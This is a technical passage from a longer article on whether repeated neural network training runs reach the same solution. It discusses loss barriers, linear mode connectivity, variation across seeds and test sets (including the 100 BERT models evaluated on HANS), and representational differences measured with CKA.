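Altıntaş and colleagues measured the final difference in four ways. The simplest is the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights, which is hard to interpret because very different weights can give the same function. The second is the loss barrier. For final weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and a loss $\ell$ on the training data, it is

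$$B(\theta,\theta')=\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big].$$

The first term is the loss at a point on the straight line between the two networks. The other two terms give the loss that point would have if loss changed linearly from one network to the other. On the two-valley function from the first section, the barrier is 0 between two searches that end in the same valley and about 0.74 between two that end in different valleys. Two networks are **linearly connected** if the barrier between them is close to zero. In practice, Altıntaş and colleagues checked eleven evenly spaced values of $\alpha$.

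The third measure is the barrier that remains after an algorithm has reordered one network's hidden units to match the other's as closely as possible. If the two runs had reached the same solution with its hidden units in a different order, a good enough reordering would remove the barrier. The fourth, angular CKA, compares the outputs of the two networks' last hidden blocks on the same inputs. It expresses their dissimilarity as an angle, from 0 for matching representations to $\pi/2$ for unrelated ones.

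### When training is sensitive

The main experiments trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. A batch perturbation of 0.01% at the start produced large barriers. Changing a single weight also did so, although that change was well below ordinary hardware noise.

The sensitivity fades quickly. When Altıntaş and colleagues applied the same perturbations 125 steps into training (0.5% of the way through), the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through, only perturbations of about 10% had any effect on the barrier. The direction of the perturbation mattered little at the start, but later, random perturbations affected the network less than perturbations in the directions that training tends to take.

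Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, but grant that a better alignment method might still find a match. The comparison of representations supports their conclusion, since larger and earlier perturbations produced larger angles as well as larger barriers. The caveat about alignment is serious for transformers. *BUMP* (2026), a paper on interpolating between networks, credits the first demonstration of linear connectivity between separately initialised transformers to 2025 work that used a broader class of symmetries than reordering. The algorithm that Altıntaş and colleagues used found no reordering to apply in the transformers they tested.

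Some training settings helped. A longer warm-up, in which the step size rises gradually from a small value, made training more stable, and so did a wider and shallower network. The two together did better than either alone, but still left barriers after perturbations at the start. (On batch size and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, *The Butterfly Effect* is inconsistent. The main text has larger batches helping and weight decay hurting, and an appendix has the reverse.)

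Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then introduced randomness, yet the final accuracies varied nearly as much as with randomness from the start. By that point, according to Altıntaş and colleagues, a small perturbation no longer creates much of a barrier. These findings seem to conflict but can both be right, because Summers and Dinneen's networks kept receiving different noise until the end, whereas Altıntaş and colleagues perturbed theirs once. Networks with a low barrier between them can also make different predictions, and Altıntaş and colleagues found that even pairs with no barrier had somewhat different representations.

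In these experiments the start strictly determined the end, since the unperturbed twins finished identical, but that is of little use when the start has to be exact to the last bit. A freshly initialised network seems to have hardly any neighbours that lead to the same place, unlike a point well inside a basin of the two-valley function. If the outcome label were "ends in the same linearly connected region", two fresh runs would almost never agree. When such runs do agree, it is nearly always under a coarser label, such as accuracy.

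### Pretrained networks

For image models, fine-tuning was more stable than training from scratch, as one would expect, because it starts from weights that have already passed through the sensitive early phase. Altıntaş and colleagues pretrained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they started from a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), perturbations of up to 1% produced barriers of 0.00. The network was about as fragile as a newly initialized one when fine-tuning started from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining.

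The stable runs still ended at different points in weight space. A perturbation of 0.001% at the start of fine-tuning left the copies 39.4 apart at the end, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. Almost any disturbance sent the copies roughly the same distance apart, whereas in a linear system the second distance would have been a thousand times the first. The copies nevertheless stayed within a region where the loss was low.

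The results for language models were more mixed. Altıntaş and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of MultiBERT, a public reproduction of BERT, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, QNLI and RTE, which both test whether one text answers or follows from another, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw the same trend when they fine-tuned three checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. A vision transformer given an extra round of pretraining had barriers about ten times as high as its counterpart without it. On a conference poster, Altıntaş and colleagues call this the "pre-training paradox" and suggest that a model can overfit its pretraining data and become brittle. That explanation is a guess, and each fine-tuning result averages only two runs,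 but the results are enough to show that more pretraining doesn't always make fine-tuning more stable.

### What replaces a basin's volume

Once training is random, a starting point no longer belongs to one basin. It has a probability of leading to each outcome instead. Let $q_j(x)$ be the chance that training from weights $x$ ends in outcome $j$, taken over the random batches and everything else that varies during the run. If the starting weights come from a distribution with density $\rho(x)$, the capture probability of outcome $j$ is the average of $q_j$ over the starts:

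$$C_j=\int q_j(x)\,\rho(x)\,dx.$$

For a deterministic search, $q_j(x)$ is 1 inside basin $j$ and 0 outside it, so the integral adds up $\rho$ over the basin. If $\rho$ is uniform, the result is the basin's share of the volume, as before.

Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, worked out this generalisation for noisy physical systems. They wanted the probability that a system returns to a desirable state after a random knock. For a deterministic system, this is the volume of a basin, weighted by how likely each knock is. The usual definition of a basin doesn't apply to noisy systems, so they replaced it with a version of the committor function, which gives the probability that a random process starting at $x$ reaches one set of states before another.

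A noisy system can also enter a state and leave it again, so the result depends on when one checks. Lindner and Hellmann stop the process at a random time, with a fixed small chance of stopping at each step, and check whether it is in the target set at that moment. As the chance of stopping shrinks to zero, their definition reduces to the ordinary basin for well-behaved deterministic systems. Neural network training is simpler in this respect because the recipe usually fixes the number of steps, so $q_j(x)$ can be the chance of being in outcome $j$ at the last step.

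Estimating $C_j$ takes no more runs than before. It might seem necessary to run training many times from each start to find $q_j(x)$, and then to average over starts. But Lindner and Hellmann point out that one run per start is enough. Drawing a start, training once and recording whether the run ended in outcome $j$ is a single yes-or-no trial that succeeds with probability $C_j$. With $n$ independent runs, the standard error is

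$$\sqrt{\frac{C_j(1-C_j)}{n}},$$

exactly as for a deterministic search. If $C_j$ is 0.9, a hundred runs estimate it to within about 0.03. The multinomial distribution for the counts carries over too.

Running the search once from each start doesn't show how $q_j$ varies between starts. In the two-valley function, the deep valley captures 58% of uniform starts because every point on its side of the hilltop leads there. A search noisy enough to reach the deep valley 58% of the time from *every* starting point would have the same capture probability. In both cases, two runs from different random starts agree 51% of the time ($0.58^2+0.42^2$). Two runs from the same start always agree in the first case, but agree only 51% of the time in the second.

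### Ten agreeing runs from one checkpoint

Reruns of a fine-tuning recipe all start at or very near one pretrained checkpoint. The distribution $\rho$ therefore covers a tiny part of weight space, and the share of agreeing runs estimates $q_j$ at or near that checkpoint.

Suppose training from one checkpoint leads to a particular behaviour with probability 0.99, while half of all other possible starts always lead to some different behaviour. Ten reruns from the checkpoint will all show the first behaviour with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, regardless of what happens from other starts. If each run instead drew its own start from the whole space, all ten would show that behaviour only about once in a thousand attempts.

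Rerunning fine-tuning from one checkpoint is the right experiment for a developer who plans to fine-tune that checkpoint again with the same recipe, because the developer wants to know $q_j$ there. But the claim that the training data lead to the behaviour also covers other checkpoints and other pretrained models. The reruns provide no direct evidence about those, and the MultiBERT results suggest that even checkpoints from a single pretraining run can differ in how reliably fine-tuning leads to the same solution.

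### Counting the seed as part of the start

A good reply is to include the random seed in the definition of the start. The randomness in a training run comes from a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it receives the same seed. If the start is the pair $(x, s)$, where $x$ is the initial weights and $s$ is the seed, then training is again a function of the start, every pair belongs to exactly one basin, and $q_j$ is unnecessary.

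It is natural to use "start" for both the initial point and the path that follows from it, as Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2018) do in *Effort Allocation and Statistical Inference for 1-Dimensional Multistart Stochastic Gradient Descent*, which studies how to divide computation between several runs. The identical twins in *The Butterfly Effect* confirm that a run's path is a function of its start, at least when the hardware behaves deterministically, which it often doesn't. Summers and Dinneen note that cuDNN's randomness can't be seeded, only turned off. Turning it off made their training about 15% slower, and leaving it on produced as much variation as new initial weights did.

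The reply therefore succeeds, apart from hardware noise. It preserves the premise that the start determines the end, and the multinomial statistics remain valid, but they now estimate a share of seeds under one training recipe. That share can change with any setting, since seed 42 produces one sequence of batches at a batch size of 32 and a different one at 64.

The pairs $(x, s)$ also lack a useful notion of distance. In multistart on a smooth function, a start close to a successful one usually succeeds too, so a few runs give evidence about the regions around them. Seed 43, however, is no closer to seed 42 in this sense than seed 9,000 is. A set of agreeing seeds therefore supports the same conclusions as any other random sample. For example, the 5% bound after 59 agreeing runs applies to other seeds under the same recipe, but not to other recipes.

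### What a seed changes

The calculation also assumes that a new seed changes everything random about the run. This isn't always true, and the people running the experiment may not notice. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, trained a new layer for LLaVA-1.5, a language model that also takes images, and repeated the training with three seeds. The seed set the initial weights and the dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Because of a configuration mistake, the seed never reached the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs went through the 665,000 training examples in the same order.

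Liu and Wu disclose the problem and describe the spread between their seeds as a lower bound on the full variation. Their three scores on BLINK, a test of visual perception, were 0.386, 0.381 and 0.391. The lower bound holds on average, but it could fail for a particular data order. The total variance is the average variance within an order plus the variance between orders, and the one order they used could have an unusually large spread.

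Agreement between training runs can be misleading when the runs share a data order. If one data order in ten leads to a different outcome and the initial weights make no difference, three runs that share an order will always agree, while three runs with independently chosen orders will all agree only 73% of the time. The three runs that share an order therefore provide only as much evidence about the effect of data order as a single run.

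Holding one source of randomness fixed probably matters less when training is unstable. In Summers and Dinneen's networks, fixing the data order would have hidden almost none of the disagreement between runs, because changing only the initial weights produced as much disagreement as varying all the sources together. In stable fine-tuning, where small disturbances die out, each source may have its own effect, so varying one won't show the effect of varying another.

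*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using very few labelled images. The seed selects those images, so two seeds train on different data and are, strictly speaking, two recipes. The loss still stayed low along the straight lines between the solutions from three seeds, both on satellite images and on photographs of pets, although the solutions were about as far from each other as from their starting weights. This agreement therefore holds across a change in training data, which an ordinary rerun leaves out.

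### Whether fine-tuned models stay in one region

Many people who work with fine-tuned models believe that reruns from one checkpoint all end up in the same place. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining models by averaging their weights, states the usual view: fine-tuning makes fairly small changes to the weights and stays within the pretrained model's loss basin, whereas training from random weights leads to disconnected regions. (A "loss basin" in this literature is a linearly connected region of low loss. It is a set of places to end, whereas the basins of multistart are sets of places to begin.)

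*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, limits the claim to models whose pretraining came close to convergence, the point at which further training barely lowers the loss. It draws on studies in which separate fine-tunes of BERT were often not linearly connected, while those of RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for much longer on more data, were. It also cites a study that found connected fine-tunes of T5, another language model, but treats this as less convincing evidence because the study trained only one pair of models per experiment. The post speculates that the largest language models resemble BERT, since they see most of their training data only once, and that different seeds will therefore lead them to generalise differently.

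The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is weak evidence about convergence, because the models differ in their data as well as in the length of their pretraining. The MultiBERT checkpoints are a cleaner test because they come from one pretraining run and differ only in how long they were trained. On two tasks, the checkpoint with the longest pretraining gave the least stable fine-tuning. This doesn't undermine the finding that RoBERTa's fine-tunes are connected, but it counts against convergence as the general explanation.

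More recent experiments mostly find that runs from a common starting point stay connected. In *Flat oceans* (2026), pairs of small networks that continued from the same partly trained checkpoint with different batch orders mostly had low loss along the straight line between their weights, while independently trained networks had much larger loss barriers. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a stronger result, because the training methods also differed. One version of each model learned to reply in French, German or Spanish from example answers, and another learned it by imitating a model instructed to do so. The behaviour survived along the straight line between the two versions in all 33 combinations of model and language. In a control where the line went the same distance in a random direction, it survived in none of the 33.

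Two runs can be almost linearly connected and still make different decisions. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) applies the straight-line test to two seeds of a model that makes decisions from text. Both runs started from the same released weights and saw the same data. Accuracy dipped by only 0.7 points along the line between them, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.5, so the two were almost linearly connected. Yet they disagreed on 8.3% of decisions. The midpoint of the line disagreed with one end on 4.2% and with the other on 4.7%. These add up to only slightly more than 8.3%, so the midpoint almost always matched at least one of the ends. Moving along the line gradually replaces one model's decisions with the other's, while accuracy barely changes.

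## One hundred BERT models that agreed on one test and split on another

Equal scores are evidence of the same solution only if the test would score different solutions differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT and gave each two tests. On the first, which resembled the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On one part of the second, scores ranged from 0% to 66%. BERT is small by current standards, but McCoy and colleagues published the weights of all 100 copies, which other researchers have since used to work out how the copies differ.

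### Two tests of sentence understanding

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis ("entailment"), contradicts it or leaves it open. The training data came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. In one pair, the premise "You outwitted me" contradicts the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me". The first test used 9,815 other pairs from the same collection.

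As in Dodge and colleagues' experiments, the seed changed only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the new output layer.

The second test, HANS, includes pairs that models get wrong if they rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words although neither implies the other. A model that always uses the shortcut gets 0% on pairs like this one, while guessing gets half right because the only possible answers are that the premise entails the hypothesis or that it doesn't. The table gives the 100 models' accuracy on the five kinds of pair where this shortcut fails.

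| Kind of sentence | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| With a relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Even someone who compared the models' MNLI answers one by one would probably have missed this and concluded that the models were much the same. On average, two models agreed on 93.1% of the sentence pairs. There were 6,526 pairs that all 100 models got right and 526 that all 100 got wrong.

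Repeated runs can also agree almost completely on a wrong rule, as they did with passive sentences. From "The student was stopped by the doctor", nearly every model concluded that the student stopped the doctor. When a passive premise did entail the hypothesis, every model scored at least 99%. So all 100 runs had learned to answer "entailment" to almost any passive pair.

### From one outcome to a hundred

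Suppose the outcome label is "scores between 83.5% and 85% on MNLI". All 100 runs get this label, so the number of different outcomes seen, $w$, is 1. Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula then gives a probability of 0.98 that the recipe has no other outcome. That is a reasonable estimate for MNLI scores, but it isn't evidence that the runs learned the same thing, because the label covers both a model that fails on every swapped sentence and one that gets two-thirds of them right.

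We can also sort the same runs into bands of ten percentage points by their accuracy on swapped sentences. The scores range from 0% to 66%, so they can fall into seven bands. If each band contains at least one run, $w$ is 7 and the probability that there are no other outcomes falls to 0.57.

Under the strictest label, two models would match only if they gave the same answers on all 9,815 MNLI examples. Two models differ on about 680 of them on average, so it is very unlikely that any two of the 100 match. If none do, $w$ is 100, and the formula gives a probability of zero that the runs have found every outcome.

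Splitting the old outcomes into smaller classes can't lower $w$, because every old outcome that a run reached contains at least one new outcome that a run reached. Replacing one test with another doesn't have to raise $w$. For example, all 100 runs agree again if the label is "scores below 5% on passive sentences". But adding tests never lowers $w$, because a label that records the results of both tests is at least as fine as either test alone.

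### Sorting the models by the lines between them

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, sorted the same 100 models without using HANS. For each pair of models, they measured the loss on MNLI examples at evenly spaced points along the straight line between the two sets of weights. From these losses they calculated the convexity gap, a stricter version of the loss barrier $B$ from the previous section:

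$$CG(\theta,\theta')=\max_{0\le\beta,\gamma\le1}B\big(\gamma\theta+(1-\gamma)\theta',\;\beta\theta+(1-\beta)\theta'\big).$$

This is the largest barrier between any two points on the line, not only between its ends, so it also detects a small hump at the bottom of a dip.

A clustering algorithm then divided the models into a group of 88 and a group of 12, with mostly small gaps within each group and large gaps between them. On the HANS pairs in the table above, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. On MNLI, the averages were 84.4% and 83.9%. The smaller group largely ignored word order. The larger group seemed to use sentence structure, but often relied on a different shortcut, treating a sentence as entailing every clause inside it. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) traced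 the difference between the best and worst models on HANS mainly to BERT's later layers.

With these two groups as outcomes, $w$ is 2 and the probability that there is no third outcome is 0.94. The smaller group's capture probability is about 12%, with a standard error of 3 points. Five runs would all have landed in the larger group 53% of the time, and ten runs 28% of the time, so a study with a typical number of seeds could easily have missed the second strategy.

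Juneja and colleagues found similar groups among 100 models fine-tuned on QQP, the duplicate-question task. On CoLA, where models judge whether a sentence is grammatical, 47 of 48 models were well connected. The remaining model did better than all the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources, so a run that differs from the rest isn't necessarily a failure.

The number of groups is less certain than their existence. Juneja and colleagues divided the BERT models into two groups, but they also divided fine-tuned RoBERTa models into two, despite seeing no clear clusters there. For BERT, the evidence that the groups are real is the pattern of gaps and the match with HANS. The clustering also depends on the training recipe, since training the new output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network removed most of it in BERT.

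Later work also links linear connectivity to generalisation. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) compares LoRA adapters trained in English with adapters trained in other languages. For natural language inference and question answering, where the English adapter already worked in the other languages, there was hardly any barrier between the two adapters. For mathematics, the adapters were not linearly connected.

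### When a curve joins two solutions

Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the two groups along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, so the barrier on the straight line doesn't separate the models in every direction. The groups count as one solution if separate solutions must have no low-loss path between them, but as two if a barrier on the straight line is enough.

A function of two variables shows how this can happen:

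$$f(x,y)=(x^2+y^2-1)^2.$$

The function is zero on a circle of radius 1 and positive everywhere else, so its lowest points form a ring around a central hill. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) goes over the hill, where the function reaches 1, but the function stays at zero along the ring.

Even the straight-line definition doesn't settle how many solutions the ring contains. The barrier between two points on the ring separated by an angle $\theta$ is $\sin^4(\theta/2)$, which is 0.06 at 60° and 0.56 at 120°. Suppose two runs count as connected when the barrier between them is below 0.1, and six runs end at points spaced 60° apart around the ring. Each run is then connected only to its two neighbours. If a chain of connections is enough to put runs in the same group, all six form one group. If every pair within a group must be connected, there are at least three groups, and there are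 two equally good ways to form three. The formulas for counting minima assume that each run belongs to exactly one outcome, so using them requires choosing a grouping rule first.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that two networks usually have a straight low-loss path between them only if they shared their early training or the units of one were reordered to match the other. Reordering doesn't always work. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), researchers completely reinitialised transformers and searched over orderings of their attention heads, but found straight low-loss paths only on small datasets. Juneja and colleagues also tried to align the BERT models, but their algorithm found nothing to reorder.

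Models connected by a curve can also behave differently. Along the curves between the two groups, the loss on MNLI hardly changed, but the loss on HANS rose to a peak. The region of low MNLI loss therefore contains models that do much worse on HANS than a typical model from the better group.

Newer models often show no separate groups. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* also tests 18 models, each trained on five rule-following behaviours with two seeds for each behaviour. At the worst point tested on the line between the two seeds, the models kept a median of 98% of what training had added. This is good evidence that most pairs were connected, but a minority may not have been. If the runs split into groups of 88% and 12%, as in BERT, two seeds would land in different groups only 21% of the time, which could leave the median unchanged.

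### Differences that come from the test

A label can also be so fine that it separates equally good models. Two such models will usually get slightly different scores on a finite test, because each happens to get different questions wrong. Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* that this explains most of the variation in scores between ordinary image-classification runs.

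Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same recipe. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. Jordan then split the test images in half and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so picking the seed with the highest test score would barely help in classifying new images.

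To estimate how much the runs really differ in quality, Jordan compared the observed variance with the variance that independent errors would produce. For a test of $n$ examples, the estimate is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(e)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}(e_i)\right),$$

where $e$ is a run's error rate on the whole test, $e_i$ is 1 if the run gets example $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and the variances are taken across runs. Independent errors alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, which is almost all of the observed 0.149. The small excess corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.033 points in accuracy on the full distribution from which the test images came.

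This is good news for anyone who only needs a model of a given quality, but Jordan's equally accurate networks still gave different answers. Jordan also gives a simplified proof of a theorem by Jiang and colleagues, which applies when the runs' votes are well calibrated. For example, of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% should be cats. Two runs then disagree, on average, on the same share of examples as each gets wrong. Summers and Dinneen's networks fit this well, as they got about 10% of images wrong and disagreed on about 10.7%.

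Jordan's argument also applies to the first BERT test. Two of McCoy and colleagues' models disagreed on 6.9% of MNLI pairs. If errors were independent, that much disagreement would give the scores a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, and 100 runs would typically span about 0.9 points. The actual span was 1.2 points, and the half-point difference between the two groups' averages is about enough to explain the excess. The small variation on MNLI could therefore be mostly noise, combined with a real difference between strategies.

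The variation on HANS is far too large to come from independent errors, which could produce a standard deviation of 17 points only on a test with fewer than nine questions.

Jordan found two exceptions to the general result, both relevant to fine-tuning. One was BERT-Large, the bigger of two standard versions of BERT. Jordan fine-tuned each version 1,000 times on MRPC, a small dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases. For BERT-Base, the standard deviation of the test score was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was only 0.21. For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation in test scores reflected differences in true accuracy between runs. This fits Dodge and colleagues' finding that some runs of BERT-Large learn a small task while others fail completely.

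The other exception was test data that differed from the training data. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Jordan doesn't know why the variation grows, but the BERT models' split on HANS fits the pattern.

### Averages and individual answers in newer models

Most research on unstable fine-tuning is still based only on overall scores. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen call the standard deviation of these scores a "narrow" measure and compare it with six other measures of instability at different levels of detail.

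Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, measured how much scores varied across seeds and how stable individual answers were. Their paper is the published version of the five-seed study in the first section, expanded to ten seeds. They fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-large (about 350 million parameters) and used LoRA on Llama 3.2-3B (about 3.2 billion). For each of 12 tasks, they calculated how often two runs gave the same answer and averaged this over all 45 pairs of seeds.

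| Task | Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Answers on which two runs differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 0.06 | 4.4 |
| WiC (word meaning in context) | RoBERTa-large | 68.6 | 2.8 | 19.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | RoBERTa-large | 83.1 | 7.4 | 13.2 |
| BoolQ | Llama 3.2-3B | 72.5 | 1.6 | 18.9 |
| COPA (causal reasoning) | RoBERTa-large | 73.0 | 16.8 | 35.1 |
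| COPA | Llama 3.2-3B | 84.2 | 5.2 | 13.2 |

(Bui and colleagues call the fourth column "variance", but their formula takes a square root, which makes it a standard deviation.)

On QQP, the ten runs had nearly identical scores, yet two runs still disagreed on one question in 23. On BoolQ, the Llama runs had scores much closer together than the RoBERTa runs did, but the Llama runs agreed with each other less often on individual answers.

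Bui and colleagues conclude that using LoRA with a modern model makes scores more stable but has little effect on the stability of individual answers. Their results support a weaker version of this, since Llama had the smaller spread in scores on 10 of the 12 tasks and its runs agreed more often on individual answers on 8. The comparison changes the model and the training method together, so it can't show which made the scores more stable.

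In safety tests, too, whether runs agree depends on the label. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each combination of model and dataset, varying only the seed, and measured their harmfulness on SORRY-Bench. Harmfulness rose substantially above the original model's in every case. But a Llama model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on the Dolly dataset, scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. All the runs agree if the label is "more harmful than before", but these two disagree if the label is "harmfulness above 0.8". The first label is enough for deciding whether fine-tuning weakens safety, but checking a model against a fixed limit on harm requires the second.

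### Language models with different pretraining seeds

Each of these fine-tuned models started from the same pretrained weights as its reruns. McCoy and colleagues guessed that their models would have varied even more if each had been pretrained separately. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares separately pretrained models from the Pythia family, using five seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It measures how much the models' predictions for the next token (a word or part of one) differ.

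Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models give a token $s$ the probabilities $p(s)$ and $p'(s)$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Unlike a comparison of answers, it depends on the models' confidence. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the same token is more likely under both models, but the divergence is 0.23. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 for one model and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, the more likely token differs, but the divergence is only 0.08.

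Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over 4,662 tokens of text and found four phases of training:

1. Until about step 16, all the models give roughly equal probability to every token, and their similarity hardly changes.
2. From step 16 to 256, the models quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is, mostly ignoring the context.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they quickly become less alike as they start to use the context, each in its own way.
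4. After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest ones hardly do so at all and finish about as far apart as they began.

The models' predictions kept improving throughout, including in the third phase, so training can make models better and less alike at the same time. The second phase also shows that models can agree closely because they have all learned the same simple thing and little else.

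The larger models' reconvergence is evidence that independent runs can approach the same behaviour without sharing any weights. But while predictions for common tokens and for function words such as "the" became stable, the models ended further apart on rare tokens than they had started. An average over ordinary text mostly reflects common tokens, so it can hide disagreement on rare ones. The largest models in the study are also tiny by current standards, so the study can't show how far the trend continues.

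Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested how much the pretraining seed affects later fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models' final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

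On new examples of the same kind, the median model got 89% right. On examples that mixed the two regions, the models' best accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 reached 30%. A random sample of ten models would have about a 57% chance of including none of those 15.

Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed, except for models already on the borderline between failing and generalising. Anyone who reran only the fine-tuning from one checkpoint would have seen agreement in most cases and missed most of the variation. The task is artificial and the model is small, but the result supports McCoy and colleagues' guess.

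### Choosing a useful label

A useful label has to be based on inputs where the alternatives would behave differently. Testing the BERT models on more MNLI questions would have measured their average accuracy more precisely, but testing them on 100 swapped sentences would have shown much more about their use of grammar. Finding such inputs requires some idea of what the alternatives are. McCoy and colleagues could use HANS because earlier work had identified the shortcuts. Comparing models by the lines between their weights requires less knowledge of the alternatives in advance, but it doesn't show which behaviours differ.

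The classes also need to be wider than the noise in the test. If McCoy and colleagues had sorted their models by MNLI accuracy to the nearest tenth of a point, they could have found 13 outcomes. With 13 outcomes in 100 runs, the formula gives a probability of only 0.16 that there are no others, even though the choice of test questions could account for most of the differences between those outcomes.

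A label such as "within one point of each other" has the same problem as the cutoff on the ring. Runs that score 76.0%, 76.8% and 77.6% match their neighbours, but the first and last don't match. Fixed bands avoid this, although they can separate two runs that fall just either side of a boundary. Measures such as the KL divergence need a cutoff and a grouping rule to count solutions. It is best to choose these before looking at the results, because one can usually find some label on which a given set of runs agrees.

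With finer labels, it also takes more runs to reach the same confidence. Under the flat prior, it takes 40 runs to reach a 0.95 probability that there are no other outcomes if every run has reached the same one, 118 if the runs have reached two outcomes, and about 1,100 if they have reached seven.

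## Networks that behave alike but differ inside

Finer tests can separate runs that a coarser test grouped together, but they still measure only outputs. Many claims about neural networks are about what happens between input and output, for example that fine-tuning strengthens a particular circuit, or that a model represents a concept as a particular direction. A researcher who finds something like this in one run may assume that other runs with the same scores contain it too. Recent measurements mostly count against this assumption, although some of the internal differences they detect may not affect what a network does.

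### Two routes to the same digits

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other trained in the opposite order, with ten passes through the data for each half. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order. Mutlu counted a pair as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of the 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 steps.

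To compare the networks' insides, Mutlu used centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure behind the angles in *The Butterfly Effect*. Show both networks the same $m$ images, record the activations of one hidden layer, and subtract the layer's average activation. For each network, fill in an $m \times m$ table whose entry for images $i$ and $j$ is the inner product of their activations. The table records which images the layer treats as similar. If $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between them:

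$$\mathrm{CKA}(K_A,K_B)=\frac{\langle K_A,K_B\rangle}{\lVert K_A\rVert\,\lVert K_B\rVert}.$$

CKA equals 1 when the tables of inner products are proportional. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the inner products, so it doesn't change CKA. Mutlu's difference score is 1 minus the average CKA of two layers.

In the 16 matched pairs, the score averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. Further training on the same data didn't remove the difference. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 steps, the average score was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 at the end, though with so few pairs the rise could be chance. The difference also appeared when the two early phases used upright and rotated copies of all ten digits instead of splitting the digits. All five of those pairs matched in accuracy, and their scores averaged 0.162.

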